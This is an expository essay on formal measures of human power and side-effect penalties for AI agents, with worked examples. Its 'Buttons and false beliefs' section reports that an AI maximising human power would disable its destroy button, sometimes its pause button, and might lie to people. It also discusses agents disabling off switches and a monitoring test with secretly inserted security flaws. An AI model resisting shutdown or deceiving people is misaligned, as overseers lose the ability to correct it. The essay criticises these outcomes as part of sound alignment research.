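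An agent that protects people's options doesn't have to make anyone use them. Salge and Polani describe an agent that prefers to stand at the top of a cliff because it could jump, but never jumps because climbing back up would be hard. If it might slip, it stands a little further from the edge.

They acknowledge that the robot needs to know what the person can do and perceive, and that somebody has to decide how much the robot's own survival counts against the person's options. In a computer game that Guckelsberger and colleagues built on these ideas, a companion character facing two attackers saved itself first and the player second. It also avoided the player's line of fire, because it treated everything the player could do as equally likely, including shooting it. The designers solved this by having it assume that the player would never kill it. The time horizon also matters, because a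 robot that looks a few steps ahead will stop a bullet but would treat an environmental law only as a restriction, since the choices the law protects come much later.

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* has since applied the same aim to a coding assistant. But empowerment is an odd measure of a person's freedom for two reasons. It doesn't depend on goals, so a panel of twenty lights that a visitor can switch on and off gives them 20 bits, slightly more than a choice among a million careers. It also assumes that the person can use every option perfectly.

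### From goals to individual power

Heitzig and Potham designed their measure of human power to correct both faults. They published it in August 2025 and revised the theory a year later. In their model, a goal is a set of states in which the person would have what they want, such as all the states in which the visitor is in the garden. The AI considers a goal family, meaning every goal the person might conceivably hold, without knowing or trying to find out which one they have. It uses a model of what the person would do if they held each goal.

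The first step is goal-attainment capability, C. If the goal already holds, C is 1. If everything has come to an end without it, C is 0. Otherwise,

C(now) = γ × the expected value of C at the next step,

where γ is a discount factor slightly below 1. With γ = 0.99, a visitor at the gate who would like to be in the garden, two steps away, has a capability of 0.99² = 0.98. If they absent-mindedly take path B one time in ten, it falls to 0.88. C is therefore the probability that the person would reach the goal if they tried, with a small deduction for delay.

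The axioms almost determine this formula. Heitzig and Potham require that capability depend only on the probabilities of trajectories, that it be 0 exactly when the goal cannot be reached, and that each state's capability increase continuously with the capabilities of the states that may follow. They add an independence condition close to von Neumann and Morgenstern's, whose theorem then shows that C is some function of an average of transformed values. The axioms leave open which transformations to use, and Heitzig and Potham use the simplest ones, which they call a pragmatic choice.

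The next step combines the capabilities for all goals into one person's power:

I = log₂ Σ C^ζ, summed over the goal family.

Here the axioms do much more of the work.

| Requirement | What it forces |
|---|---|
| Names of goals don't matter, every gain in capability counts, goals with equal capability in two situations don't affect how the situations compare, and unreachable goals add nothing | A sum of some function of each capability |
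| Moving capability from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one raises power | A function that curves upwards |
| Delaying all goals equally never changes a ranking | A power, C^ζ, with ζ above 1 |
| Power adds up across independent situations | The logarithm |

The last requirement is the easiest to check. If a visitor can choose any of three rooms and, separately, any of four dishes, they can bring about twelve combinations, and log₂ 12 = log₂ 3 + log₂ 4.

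The exponent ζ controls how much reliability matters. With ζ = 2, someone who can choose between two sure outcomes has log₂(1 + 1) = 1 bit of power. Someone who can choose between two coin tosses, with four different results between them, can attain each result with probability one half, which gives log₂(4 × ¼) = 0 bits. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues interpret the formula by imagining that one of N possible goals is drawn at random and that the person attains it with probability C^ζ. Then I is log₂ N plus log₂ of the person's overall chance of success. With ζ = 2, it is as if the person had to attain the goal twice in a row. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also link the two measures by a chain of inequalities.

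| Situation | Empowerment | Human power, ζ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Three rooms, each certain | 1.58 | 1.58 |
| Three rooms, 80% chance of reaching the chosen one | 0.66 | 0.94 |
| Choice between two sure outcomes | 1 | 1 |
| Choice between two coin tosses, four outcomes | 1 | 0 |
| Two rooms, 60% chance of reaching the chosen one | 0.03 | −0.47 |
| Corridor that leads only to the library | 0 | 0 |
| Guard rolls a die to pick one of three rooms | 0 | −1.58 |

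These figures omit the discount. The 2026 version also counts the person's present state as an attained goal, which adds to each sum and keeps power from falling below zero. The paper's worked examples leave that goal out.

The corridor and guard examples show why Heitzig and Potham favour ζ = 2. With this exponent, someone who chooses freely among three rooms has all the power and scores 1.58, while someone whose room depends entirely on the die has none and scores −1.58. The corridor, where neither the person nor chance decides anything, scores 0, exactly halfway between them. This symmetry is elegant, but it isn't a strong reason to prefer one exponent for an AI that people will live with.

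A drawback of this choice is that a visitor in the corridor scores higher than one who can choose between two rooms and gets the one they want 60% of the time. An AI using this measure would rather send someone down the corridor than offer them those two rooms. Two options score higher than the corridor only if each succeeds more than 71% of the time, though that threshold falls towards 50% as ζ approaches 1. It's odd to say that the corridor gives people more power, even if some people would accept less choice for the sake of predictability.

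### Adding up people, moments and chances

An AI that serves more than one person needs a way to combine their power. Heitzig and Potham use

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI), summed over people.

As before, treating everyone alike and ignoring people whose power doesn't change lead to a sum. The exponential comes from three further requirements: adding a person with unlimited power doesn't change P, delaying everyone's goals equally never changes a ranking, and moving power from a more powerful person to a less powerful one raises P. Additivity across independent situations again gives the logarithm, but only when there is one person, because no formula of this kind can be additive for several people.

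The number ξ sets how strongly the AI protects the weakest. With ξ = 1, if Ana and Ben each have two sure options, or one bit, the sum is ½ + ½ = 1. If Ana loses one of her options, she has no choice left and her term rises to 1, so the total exceeds 1, which is worse, however many options Ben gains.

This protection can fail when several other people gain. If Ben and Carla both go from two options to five, the sum falls from 1.5 to 1.4, and the AI should take away Ana's last choice. Gains to k other people who start with one bit each can never outweigh her loss if k is at most 2^ξ − 1. This protects her against gains to three others when ξ = 2 and seven when ξ = 3. Protecting her against gains to a million others would take a ξ of about 20, and P would then depend almost entirely on the least powerful person. Heitzig and Potham concede that their aversion to inequality may seem extreme and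 defend it as a form of minimal individual rights, but at ξ = 1, the value they used in 2025, it gives one person little protection against gains to many others.

Each ordinary person added to the list, including by birth, also lowers the score. With ξ = 1, for example, one person with one bit gives P = 1, while two such people give P = 0. The model avoids this problem by fixing the list of people in advance. An AI that planned for generations couldn't do that, and according to the paper, it would probably face problems like those that population ethics raises for theories of welfare.

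For time and chance, the axioms allow three forms each: one that is neutral about unevenness, one that favours it and one that penalises it. Heitzig and Potham choose the penalty in both cases, so this part of the formula expresses a value judgement that the axioms leave open. Long-term power is

L = −log₂ E[(Σ γᵤ 2^(−ηPᵤ))^ρ],

where the sum runs over future moments u, γᵤ gives later moments less weight, and E averages over what might happen. For one person, with ξ, η and ρ all equal to 1 and no discounting, two bits at each of two moments give L = 1. Four bits at one moment and none at the other give −0.09. Chance works similarly. At a single moment, a coin toss between four bits and none counts as 0.91 bits, less than half of what a sure two bits would count for.

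The AI then chooses each action with probability proportional to 2^(βQ), where Q is the long-term power, in bits, that the action leads to. If β is 5, as in Heitzig and Potham's 2025 simulation, the AI is 32 times as likely to choose an action as one that scores one bit lower. They call this soft maximisation, and they prefer it to always taking the top-scoring action because the score may be slightly wrong, which Cross and colleagues also warn about. In a talk on the method, Heitzig said that an AI that fully maximised the measure would be "guaranteed" not to disempower humanity, but only according to its model of the world and this definition of power.

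Under soft maximisation, an AI that has one good action and a hundred that are each a bit worse takes one of the worse ones 76% of the time. The policy's safety therefore depends on how finely someone has divided up the list of actions.

### What such an AI would do

Unlike empowerment, human power can fall when a person gets more options. Suppose the person follows the Boltzmann model, in which β now stands for how reliably they pick what they want. With k options, they pick the right one with probability e^β/(e^β + k − 1). Heitzig and Potham show that their power is greatest when the menu has about

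k = (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1)

options. For β = 3 and ζ = 2, this is roughly 19.

| Options on the menu | Chance of picking the intended one | Power in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 83% | 1.80 |
| 19 | 53% | 2.40 |
| 100 | 17% | 1.51 |

This is an improvement on maximising empowerment, which would lead an AI to keep adding options. But a diner with the ideal menu of 19 dishes gets the wrong dish nearly half the time, and many diners would prefer a shorter menu. Raising ζ to 3 cuts the ideal menu to about ten dishes, and the diner then gets the right dish 69% of the time. It seems better to learn the best value of ζ from people than to derive it from symmetry.

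People's mistakes also give the AI a reason to check its orders. In another of the paper's examples, a person wants the AI to do either A or B and gives the wrong answer 10% of the time. The AI can commit to acting only after the person has stated the same choice k times in a row, and it starts again if the answers differ. With γ = 0.99, the person's capability is 89.1% if the AI obeys at once, 96.4% if it requires the choice twice, and 95.8% if it requires it three times. So the person gives the order and confirms it once. (The 2025 version says that the AI "asks back" twice, but the 2026 proof counts the original order as one of the two.)

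Asking more often isn't always better, because each extra question takes time and gives the person another chance to make a mistake. The best number of statements is three at an error rate of 30%, but it falls back to two at 48%, when the person's word is hardly better than a coin toss. The example assumes the AI cares only about the person's power at that moment. An AI that also cared about the person's later power would have a further reason to ask before doing something irreversible, since the person can still change their mind while it waits.

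Unlike an AI in an assistance game, this one never estimates what the person wants, so it doesn't stop asking as it becomes more confident about that. It does use an estimate of how often the person makes mistakes, and if that estimate is wrong, it will ask too much or too little.

The measure also gives the AI a reason to make promises. A person can't use a machine with ten unlabelled buttons to pursue a goal, even if the machine would react helpfully to each button. If the AI labels the buttons and commits to the labels, it makes more goals attainable without having to guess which one the person has. Heitzig and Potham prove that, in their model with one perfectly rational person, an AI loses nothing by committing in advance to what it would have done anyway, and it usually gains. If there are fewer buttons than goals, the AI would look for the set of labelled behaviours that together serve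 as many goals as possible. The result is something like an assistant that follows instructions, although nobody has told the AI to do so.

The robot also has a reason to follow social norms. If people expect others to pass on the right, a robot that passes on the left makes it harder for them to get anywhere. Heitzig and Potham argue for this informally, without a theorem. For similar reasons, the AI would usually divide money equally between two people, concentrating it on one of them only if power rose very steeply with wealth.

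### Buttons and false beliefs

Some of the predictions are less welcome. Heitzig and Potham consider an AI with a pause button and a destroy button, either of which it can disable. Each working button adds to a person's power by giving them one more thing they can bring about. But using a button also takes away the AI's help, temporarily if they pause it and permanently if they destroy it. For most settings of the model, the AI keeps the pause button working and disables the destroy button.

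In the paper's numerical example, a person has 100 bits of power with the AI's help and 90 without it, and γ is 0.99. The AI leaves the pause button on if it expects the person to press it at fewer than about one in eleven opportunities. By the paper's approximate formula, it leaves the destroy button on only if it expects the person to press it at fewer than about one in a thousand opportunities.

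The proof seems to contain a slip that makes the AI look more willing to be paused than it would be. The proof scores y bits of power as y^(−ξη), whereas the main formula gives 2^(−ξηy). Under the proof's scoring with ξη = 1, a drop from 100 bits to 90 during a pause raises the term that the AI tries to keep small from 1/100 to 1/90, about 11%. Under the main formula, the same loss multiplies that term by 2^10, or about a thousand, so the AI disables the pause button unless it expects to be paused less than once in a thousand moments. The AI is more willing to be paused if it believes it is less useful. If its help were worth only three bits, it would accept being paused in about one moment in seven. Under either scoring it would disable the destroy button, and the main formula gives it even more reason to.

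The AI may also mislead people about one another. Suppose two fishers share a pond, and each would overfish if they knew the other wouldn't report it. The AI could falsely tell each that the other is sure to report it. Both would then hold back, which would preserve the pond and leave them both more options for next year. Heitzig and Potham suggest discouraging such lies by penalizing any gap between what people believe about others and what the AI's own model predicts.

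The paper lists other side effects. An AI that does research for people might gain more power than they do, because only the AI understands some of the findings. The AI would also give someone the means to harm themselves only if it expected that they most probably wouldn't, so a climber might have to convince it of this before getting a rope.

Heitzig and Potham reply that these things happen only when they increase human power as L measures it, so it isn't clear that they are undesirable. This is a reasonable answer about the inequality between a helpful AI and the people it helps, but a poor one about the destroy button. People want such a button mainly for cases where the AI's measure or its model of the world is wrong, and its estimate of how much it helps them is then very unreliable. An AI that mistakenly judged itself indispensable would disable the button because, by its own estimate,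 doing so would increase human power.

The proposed precaution is to make the AI plan as if there were a small probability that it will break down, or even start minimising human power. The AI would then have a reason not to let people become too dependent on it. This should help, but the designer has to choose the probability, and the proposal doesn't include a calculation of how the precaution would change the AI's treatment of the buttons.

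### What the AI has to know

All these predictions assume an AI with a good model of the world's states, actions and transition probabilities. The theory also assumes that no state recurs, which makes it possible to calculate everything backwards from the end. Real environments are far too large for this calculation, so an AI would have to approximate it.

The model of human behaviour is harder to get right. In the 2025 version, people act partly from habit and partly by imperfect calculation, and they have fixed expectations about what others will do. They also assume the worst about anything the AI hasn't promised. Heitzig and Potham say this last assumption isn't meant to be realistic, but is included to give the AI a reason to make promises. This is a sensible design, but it means the number the AI maximises is designed partly to make it behave well, not only to estimate people's power.

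Errors in this model can be convenient for the AI. If the model overestimates how well people cope with choices, the AI can raise their measured power by giving them complicated menus that they can't use. It can also do so by providing something easy, if the goal family happens to contain many versions of it. Heitzig and Potham warn of such "wishful thinking" and call for independent attempts to break the approach. To reduce the discretion over goals, they suggest counting every state as one goal, though that brings back the problem of choosing a list of states.

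They also describe a compromise with assistance games, in which the AI learns which goals a person is likely to have and gives those goals more weight. The faster it learned, the more it would behave like an ordinary assistant. A more cautious alternative treats human power as a constraint instead of a goal. The AI would help its user as usual, but could take an action only if it expected long-term human power to be at least as high as if today's level continued indefinitely. This would leave much less room for error in the measure, although in some situations no available action might pass the test.

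## Penalising actions that close off futures

An AI can keep its ordinary task of helping its user, with the added restriction that it may not let human power fall. Researchers have tried designs like this for about a decade, usually with a penalty instead of a hard limit, and mainly to avoid side effects. For example, a robot that carries a box across a room shouldn't break the vase in its path, and no designer can list everything else it shouldn't break.

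Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, describe the general form. At each step the agent receives

r(s, a) − β × d(new state; baseline state).

Here r is the ordinary task reward, and the baseline is a state to compare the new one with. The term d measures how far the new state deviates from the baseline, and β sets how much that deviation counts. A penalty is more flexible than a ban. A machine that must always be able to return to its starting state could never make an omelette, because breaking eggs is irreversible. Under a penalty, it can break them if the reward for the omelette outweighs the penalty.

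### Three ways to measure the loss

Suppose a robot has to clear square 2 in this small room, where a box is standing.

```
wall |  .    .    .    .  | wall
wall |  1   [2]   3    4  | wall
     ──────── wall ────────
```

The robot can push the box but not pull it. It can push the box left or right along the wall by walking round through the top row. Squares 1 and 4 are corners, and a box in a corner stays there because the robot can't get behind it. The robot starts on the right, so pushing left into the corner is quicker. To keep the arithmetic short, the state is just the box's square, and each push takes one step.

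The reachability of a state is γⁿ, where n is the smallest number of steps needed to get there, or 0 if the robot can't get there at all. With γ = 0.9, the values are:

| | Square 1 | Square 2 | Square 3 | Square 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot does nothing (box on 2) | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| Robot pushes left (box on 1) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Robot pushes right (box on 3) | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 |

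Relative reachability, the measure that Krakovna and colleagues proposed, is the average loss across all states, ignoring gains:

d = (1/|S|) Σ max(R(baseline; s) − R(new; s), 0).

The penalty is (0 + 1 + 0.9 + 0.81)/4 = 0.68 for pushing left and (0.09 + 0.1 + 0 + 0)/4 = 0.05 for pushing right. If walking round reduces the robot's task reward by 0.1, the robot will still walk round whenever β is above about 0.16.

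Earlier methods penalised an agent only for losing the ability to return to its starting state. If the task requires any irreversible step, the agent already gets the full penalty, so its penalty is the same whether it then breaks one vase or a hundred. Counting the reachable states doesn't work either. Suppose a robot breaks one vase in a world where a different vase would otherwise have broken. The number of reachable states is the same in both cases, but Krakovna and colleagues calculate a penalty of 1/4, because the robot can no longer reach particular states that it could otherwise have reached. They point out that a penalty on lost empowerment could miss this loss.

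Attainable utility preservation replaces the list of states with a list of auxiliary reward functions, which are goals the agent isn't pursuing but should remain able to pursue. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, define the penalty as

Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, nothing)| / Σ Qᵢ(s, nothing),

and subtract λ times this from the task reward. Qᵢ(s, a) is the most discounted reward the agent could collect under auxiliary function i if it took action a now. Suppose one function pays 1 per step while the box is on square 1, and another pays 1 per step while it is on square 4.

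| Auxiliary goal | Do nothing | Push left | Push right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box on square 1 | 8.1 | 9 | 7.29 |
| Box on square 4 | 7.29 | 0 | 8.1 |

The penalty for pushing left is (0.9 + 7.29)/15.39 = 0.53, and for pushing right it is (0.81 + 0.81)/15.39 = 0.11. Part of each penalty is for a gain, since either push brings the box closer to one of the goals. Turner and colleagues penalise gains because an agent that is about to be shut down can greatly increase what it can achieve by disabling its off switch, and a penalty on losses alone would not discourage this. However, penalising gains also gives the agent less reason to make improvements that people would welcome.

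The future-tasks method gives a reward for preserved abilities instead of a penalty for lost ones. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, argue that side effects matter because people may later want the agent to do something else in the same place. Their extra reward is

β D(s) Σ F(i) Vᵢ(s),

where F(i) is the probability of future task i and Vᵢ is γⁿ if the agent needs n steps to complete it. D is 1 when the current task ends and 1 − γ before that. In the full version, a future task pays only once an imaginary second agent, starting from the baseline state, would have completed it too. In a world without chance, Vᵢ is then γ to the power of whichever agent's number of steps is larger.

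If each square is equally likely to be the next goal, β is 1, and the current task ends with the push, then pushing left earns 0.225 and pushing right earns 0.855. Leaving the box alone would earn 0.9025, so the pushes fall short by 0.68 and 0.05, which are exactly the relative reachability penalties. Krakovna and colleagues show that the two methods always give the same incentives in deterministic environments.

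### Choosing the baseline

Only the robot moves things in the box room, so it makes no difference whether the baseline is the starting state or the state that would follow from doing nothing. The choice matters when the world also changes by itself.

An agent that compares everything with the starting state has a reason to prevent change. Krakovna and colleagues tested this in a toy restaurant, where a conveyor belt carries sushi to a hungry customer. Once the customer eats the sushi, the agent can't reach any state that contains it, so the agent takes the dish off the belt first, a behaviour they call interference.

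The 2020 paper defines an agent as having an incentive to interfere if, with no task reward, it could earn more of the extra reward by departing from the default course than by following it. Suppose the world will drift from state 0 to state 1 unless the agent prevents it, and let F(s) be the probability that state s is the next goal. Without a baseline, an agent rewarded for future tasks prevents the drift whenever F(0) > (1 − γ)F(1). With γ = 0.99, it does so unless state 1 is at least a hundred times as likely as state 0 to be the next goal. Using the second agent as a baseline removes this incentive, because the first agent can then never score higher than it would by following the default course.

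The proof assumes that nothing in the environment happens by chance. If a visitor has a 10% chance of knocking over a vase, the robot should let that happen in the cases where it would, and avoid knocking the vase over itself in the rest. This requires information about which case the robot is in, and Krakovna and colleagues don't see how to provide that outside a simulation.

The inaction baseline is the state the world would be in if the agent had never acted. It prevents interference, but it can lead the agent to undo its own work. Suppose a vase is about to fall off a conveyor belt and break, and the agent earns a reward for rescuing it. The vase would have broken without the agent, so the agent is penalised at every later step for the vase being intact. The agent can collect its reward and then put the vase back on the belt to stop the penalty.

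Turner and colleagues instead compare each action with skipping only that action, which they call the stepwise inaction baseline. The agent is penalised only once for each change, so it gains nothing by undoing the change. But an agent that drops a vase from a tall building avoids the penalty entirely. The vase is still intact just after the drop, and by the time it lands, it would break even if the agent did nothing. The remedy is to simulate several further steps of doing nothing, both with and without the action, and compare the results.

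Even with this simulation, the penalty can give a robot the wrong incentives. Suppose a robot opens the front door to go to the shop, and the wind will break a vase if the door stays open. The robot is penalised for the vase when it opens the door, but closing it doesn't reduce that penalty, so the robot leaves the door open. Or suppose a robot is driving a passenger along a winding road. Doing nothing would crash the car and spill the passenger's coffee anyway, so the robot gets no penalty for spilling it.

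For the future-tasks method, Krakovna and colleagues went back to running the baseline from the beginning. They rely on the task reward to keep the agent from undoing what it has achieved. If the agent earns its reward for every state in which the vase is intact, instead of for the act of rescuing it, the agent has no reason to put the vase back in danger. This seems a reasonable compromise, since designers usually know better what they want done than what they want left alone. But they still have to specify which effects are part of the task, which is some of the work the penalty was supposed to spare them.

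### From small grids to language models

The original experiments used tiny grids. In a 2018 test much like the box room, agents penalised only for making the baseline state unreachable pushed the box into the corner. The relative reachability and attainable utility penalties both gave nearly the best possible result.

Turner and colleagues then used five grids, each testing for a different fault, and up to 30 randomly generated auxiliary functions. Their full method passed all five. Relative reachability with an inaction baseline failed two, disabling an off switch in one and putting a rescued vase back on the belt in the other. Turner and colleagues thought it would have passed with their baseline and a penalty on gains. They also found that as few as five random functions were enough, and took this as evidence that the ability to pursue one goal usually goes with the ability to pursue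 others. That may be true, but the result could also reflect how simple the grids are, since almost any random function depends on where the crate is in a grid with only one crate.

Finishing the task ends the episode and the chance to pursue any auxiliary goal, so the penalty for finishing equals the weight λ. Because the reward for finishing is 1, an agent with λ above 1 never finishes.

The calculations quickly become difficult. In the 2020 experiments, the exact future-tasks method avoided every side effect in the grids where it could run, but it ran out of memory on a puzzle with three boxes. An agent using a small neural network to approximate the method on that puzzle still caused about one side effect per attempt, compared with three for an agent with no extra reward. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020) applied attainable utility preservation to a larger video game,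 using a single auxiliary function that the system learned from random exploration.

Recent work on language models often keeps the form of the penalty without calculating possible futures. In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026), weaker models score each action that a stronger agent proposes. The penalty is the total difference between those scores and the scores for a cautious default action. Its weight, λ, rises after a harmful action and falls after a harmless one, so a designer can set a target rate of harm instead of guessing λ.

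They tested this on 300 programming tasks in which the agent sometimes had secret instructions to insert a security flaw. With a 5% target, flawed code got through 5% of the time, compared with 55% without oversight. But the share of tasks solved fell from 29% to 14.3%, barely above the 12% for always choosing the cautious default. The overseers judged whether code looked suspicious, not how it affected what anyone could do afterwards, so the test provides evidence about tuning penalties but little about the value of open futures.

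*Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) stays closer to the original idea. It uses a stepwise inaction baseline and penalises only negative changes, so it lacks the protection against disabling an off switch that Turner and colleagues get from penalising gains.

Other researchers assess whether an agent that uses outside software can undo each of its actions. *POLAR* (2026) gives an action a high score if another action reverses it, a lower score if the agent can only compensate for it, and zero if it is irreversible. For example, a booking that the agent could cancel for an 80% refund might score 0.8. People still have to describe the tools and decide how serious each kind of loss is. *Revisable by Design* (2026) argues that better planning can't remove the loss involved in undoing an action once the agent has taken it. It recommends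 changing the tools, for instance by adding a way to cancel, which is good advice whatever the agent is trying to maximise.

### Staying in a desirable region

Sustainability researchers study the related question of whether a society can stay within acceptable limits or get back to them. They use two concepts from viability theory, a branch of control theory. The viability kernel of a desirable region is the set of all states from which some course of action keeps the system in the region forever. The capture basin of a target is the set of all states from which some course of action brings the system to the target.

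Suppose a village needs to catch at least 3 tonnes of fish a year from a pond. The fish left after the catch double by the next year, up to the pond's limit of 8 tonnes. With 5 tonnes in the pond, the village can eat this year, but only 4 tonnes will be there next year and 2 the year after. The procedure for finding the kernel starts with a list of every stock, in whole tonnes, that allows a full catch this year, which is 3 to 8 tonnes. It then repeatedly removes any stock that must lead to one outside the list the next year. The first pass leaves 5 to 8 tonnes, the second leaves 6 to 8, and further passes remove nothing. *Monotone Viability Learning for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds a training method on this procedure.

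Heitzig, Kittel and colleagues (2016), in *Topology of sustainable management of dynamical systems with desirable states*, developed a finer classification that distinguishes what happens by default from what people can achieve by managing the system. Kittel, Koch and colleagues (2017), in *Operationalization of Topology of Sustainable Management to Estimate Qualitatively Different Regions*, restated it in terms of viability theory so that a computer could find the regions. If the villagers catch 4 tonnes a year by default but can agree to catch less, the pond has these regions:

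| Stock in tonnes | Region | What the village can do |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | Shelter | Catch the usual 4 tonnes forever |
| 7 | Glade | Catch 3 tonnes this year and reach the shelter without going hungry |
| 6 | Lake | Catch 3 tonnes every year, or go hungry once to reach the shelter |
| 3 to 5 | Sunny upstream | Reach the shelter, but only by going hungry |
| 1 or 2 | Dark upstream | Go hungry now and reach the shelter later |
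| 0 | Trench | Nothing, because the fish are gone |

In the lake, the village can either avoid hunger for as long as it keeps managing the pond, or accept one bad year and then be safe without any effort. If nobody could ever persuade the villagers to go hungry, 6 tonnes would be a backwater, where they could avoid hunger indefinitely but never reach the shelter. The classification also includes eddies, where a society can return to the desirable region again and again but never stay, and abysses, where it can return only a limited number of times. In a manuscript of the 2016 article, *Topology of sustainable management in the Earth System*, Heitzig and colleagues describe another choice, between uninterrupted safety and greater flexibility, so the safest state isn't always the one with the most options.

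All of these regions depend on first dividing states into desirable and undesirable. If the village needed 4 tonnes a year instead of 3, the kernel would shrink to the single stock of 8 and the lake would disappear, although the fish would breed as before. Kittel and colleagues study a model of the climate and the economy in which someone has to choose both limits of the desirable region, a maximum for atmospheric carbon and a minimum for economic output. *Viability of Future Actions* (2025), which applies the theory to learning agents, also starts from a given set of failures to avoid.

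Relative reachability needs no such division only because it gives every state the same weight. A robot is penalised as much for making a disastrous state unreachable as for cutting off a good state that was equally easy to reach. Krakovna and colleagues suggest learning different weights from human feedback, which would make the penalty depend on people's judgements about which states matter.

### Whose options count

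Suppose someone's bedroom door opens onto square 3, and they aren't strong enough to move the box. Pushing the box to the right would then trap them in the bedroom, but the penalties would still be 0.05 and 0.11, because the robot can push the box back at any time. Pushing it into the corner would leave the door clear, but the penalties would be 0.68 and 0.53. Relative reachability, attainable utility preservation and future tasks therefore all give the robot a reason to block the door.

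This happens because all three measure what the agent itself can do. Heitzig and Potham criticise the first two for this, and *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) criticises attainable utility preservation and future tasks for the same reason. One possible defence is that people can use the robot's abilities by giving it orders. That works for an owner who can tell the robot to move the box, but not for a neighbour whose orders it ignores.

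Viability kernels measure what the managers of a system can do with it. This comes closer to measuring people's options, but it treats a fishing village as a single manager, so the kernel is the same no matter which family goes without fish.

Heitzig and Potham's measure of human power is based on the person's abilities instead of the agent's. They describe its first step as a hybrid of reachability and attainable utility. In the box room, the robot would sharply lower the trapped person's score by blocking the door, unless it would move the box when the person needed to get out.

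That exception matters because a person may be able to get somewhere only while somebody else cooperates. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) argue in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* that measures of reachability miss this loss of influence. They trained assistants to increase one simulated person's empowerment in small grids and measured the effect on a bystander. In 27% to 96% of the grids, depending on the assistant's abilities and objective, the bystander had less empowerment than with a reference assistant. The bystander followed a fixed pattern of behaviour, so the figures don't measure how often real people would find a way around the loss, but they do show that an assistant can protect one person's options while reducing another's, without any intention to harm.

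## Whether a structural account is a utility function in another form

Relative reachability, empowerment and human power are each expressed as a number that an AI tries to raise or keep from falling. A sceptic can fairly object that decision theorists have studied agents that maximise a number since von Neumann and Morgenstern, and that calling the number "power" instead of "utility" doesn't obviously make an agent behave differently.

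### The sceptic's case

Some of the best evidence for this view comes from the structural side. In 2025, Heitzig and Potham wrote their AI's objective as an expected discounted return, the same quantity that an ordinary learning agent accumulates, with a score for aggregate human power as the reward at each moment. In the 2026 version, if the parameter ρ is 1, long-term power L and present power P satisfy

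−2^(−L(now)) = −2^(−ηP(now)) + γ × the expected value of −2^(−L(next)).

Reinforcement learning uses an equation of this form to calculate a state's value from the reward there and the next state's value. Heitzig and Potham call the first term on the right an "intrinsic reward". They also concede in a footnote that goal-attainment capability could be seen as "a kind of 'utility'", though it always lies between 0 and 1, so one person's can't swamp everyone else's.

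Kreps's theorem similarly represents a preference for flexibility, in the form of larger menus, as a sum of utilities over future tastes. The sceptic's most general argument is that if someone can rank a finite list of situations without contradiction, numbering them from worst to best gives a utility function. If the description of each situation includes what the person could have done, as in Sen's x/S notation, a situation can get a higher number for its open options, just as it can for any other feature.

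Whether a structural account is a utility function in another form depends on what counts as a utility function. In the weakest sense, a utility function only assigns numbers that preserve a ranking, and this is possible for almost any ranking. Expected utility over trajectories also requires the agent to judge a plan by averaging the scores of the trajectories it might lead to, weighted by their probability. A reward function further requires each trajectory's score to be a discounted sum of scores for single steps.

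*The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) gives the exact condition for the last case. A Markov reward, the ordinary kind that ignores history, can represent someone's preferences over policies (rules for choosing actions) if and only if those preferences satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms and a fifth called temporal γ-indifference. The fifth axiom means, roughly, that putting the same step in front of two futures shrinks the difference in value between them by the factor γ.

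Long-term human power meets this condition only when ρ is 1. For any other value of ρ, the AI still averages over trajectories, but it first raises each trajectory's total to the power ρ. Skalse and Abate prove that when γ is at least 0.5, two reward functions that rank all conceivable trajectories in the same order can have returns that differ only by a scale factor and an added constant. So no reward function can reproduce the transformed totals unless each state's description includes the history that led to it.

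### A door that locks in one world

Adding history doesn't help with modal tasks, such as always being able to return to the start. Unlike an ordinary reward, a modal reward also depends on the transition function. Skalse and Abate proved that, for a given modal reward in any one environment, some ordinary reward function ranks policies in the same order. No ordinary reward function does so in every environment, unless the modal reward is "vacuous".

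The first half is easy to prove because, in a fixed environment, the modal reward gives one number for each state and action, which makes it an ordinary reward function. The second half is true by definition, because Skalse and Abate call a modal reward vacuous exactly when some ordinary reward matches it in every environment. The result therefore matters only if some modal rewards aren't vacuous, and two very small environments are enough to show that some aren't.

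```
World 1 (door opens from inside):   home <──> room
World 2 (door locks behind you):    home ───> room
```

In both worlds a visitor starts at home, where they can stay or enter the room. In the room they can stay or try the door. The worlds differ only in whether trying the door works. The task is to always be able to return home, so the visitor gets −1 for every step spent somewhere with no way home, and 0 otherwise.

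Now compare two policies, "stay home" and "enter and stay". A visitor who follows the first is at home at every step in both worlds. A visitor who follows the second is at home once and then in the room forever, again in both worlds. Neither visitor ever tries the door. An ordinary reward function must therefore give "stay home" some return x in both worlds, and "enter and stay" some return y in both worlds. With γ = 0.9, the returns are:

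| | World 1 | World 2 |
|---|---|---|
| "Stay home", ordinary reward | x | x |
| "Enter and stay", ordinary reward | y | y |
| "Stay home", modal reward | 0 | 0 |
| "Enter and stay", modal reward | 0 | −9 |

An ordinary reward function matches the modal reward in World 1 only if x equals y, and in World 2 only if x is greater than y, so no ordinary reward function can match it in both.

The argument holds whether or not rewards are added up step by step. The scores x and y could come from a utility function over whole trajectories, a rule that uses the full history, or a risk-averse rule, because each would still give the same trajectory the same score.

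A designer who only wants a good policy to be optimal doesn't need a reward that ranks every policy correctly. A penalty for being in the room makes "stay home" optimal in both worlds. Skalse and Abate require the whole ordering because training in a complex environment seldom finds the best policy, so the reward also has to rank the imperfect ones correctly.

But even the best policy can depend on the lock. Suppose each step in the room is also worth 0.5 to the visitor. Under the combined modal reward, "enter and stay" is worth 4.5 in World 1 and −4.5 in World 2, so the visitor should enter only in World 1. An ordinary reward has to rank the two policies the same way in both worlds, so it will either keep the visitor out of the room in World 1, where they could freely leave, or send them into it in World 2, where they would be trapped.

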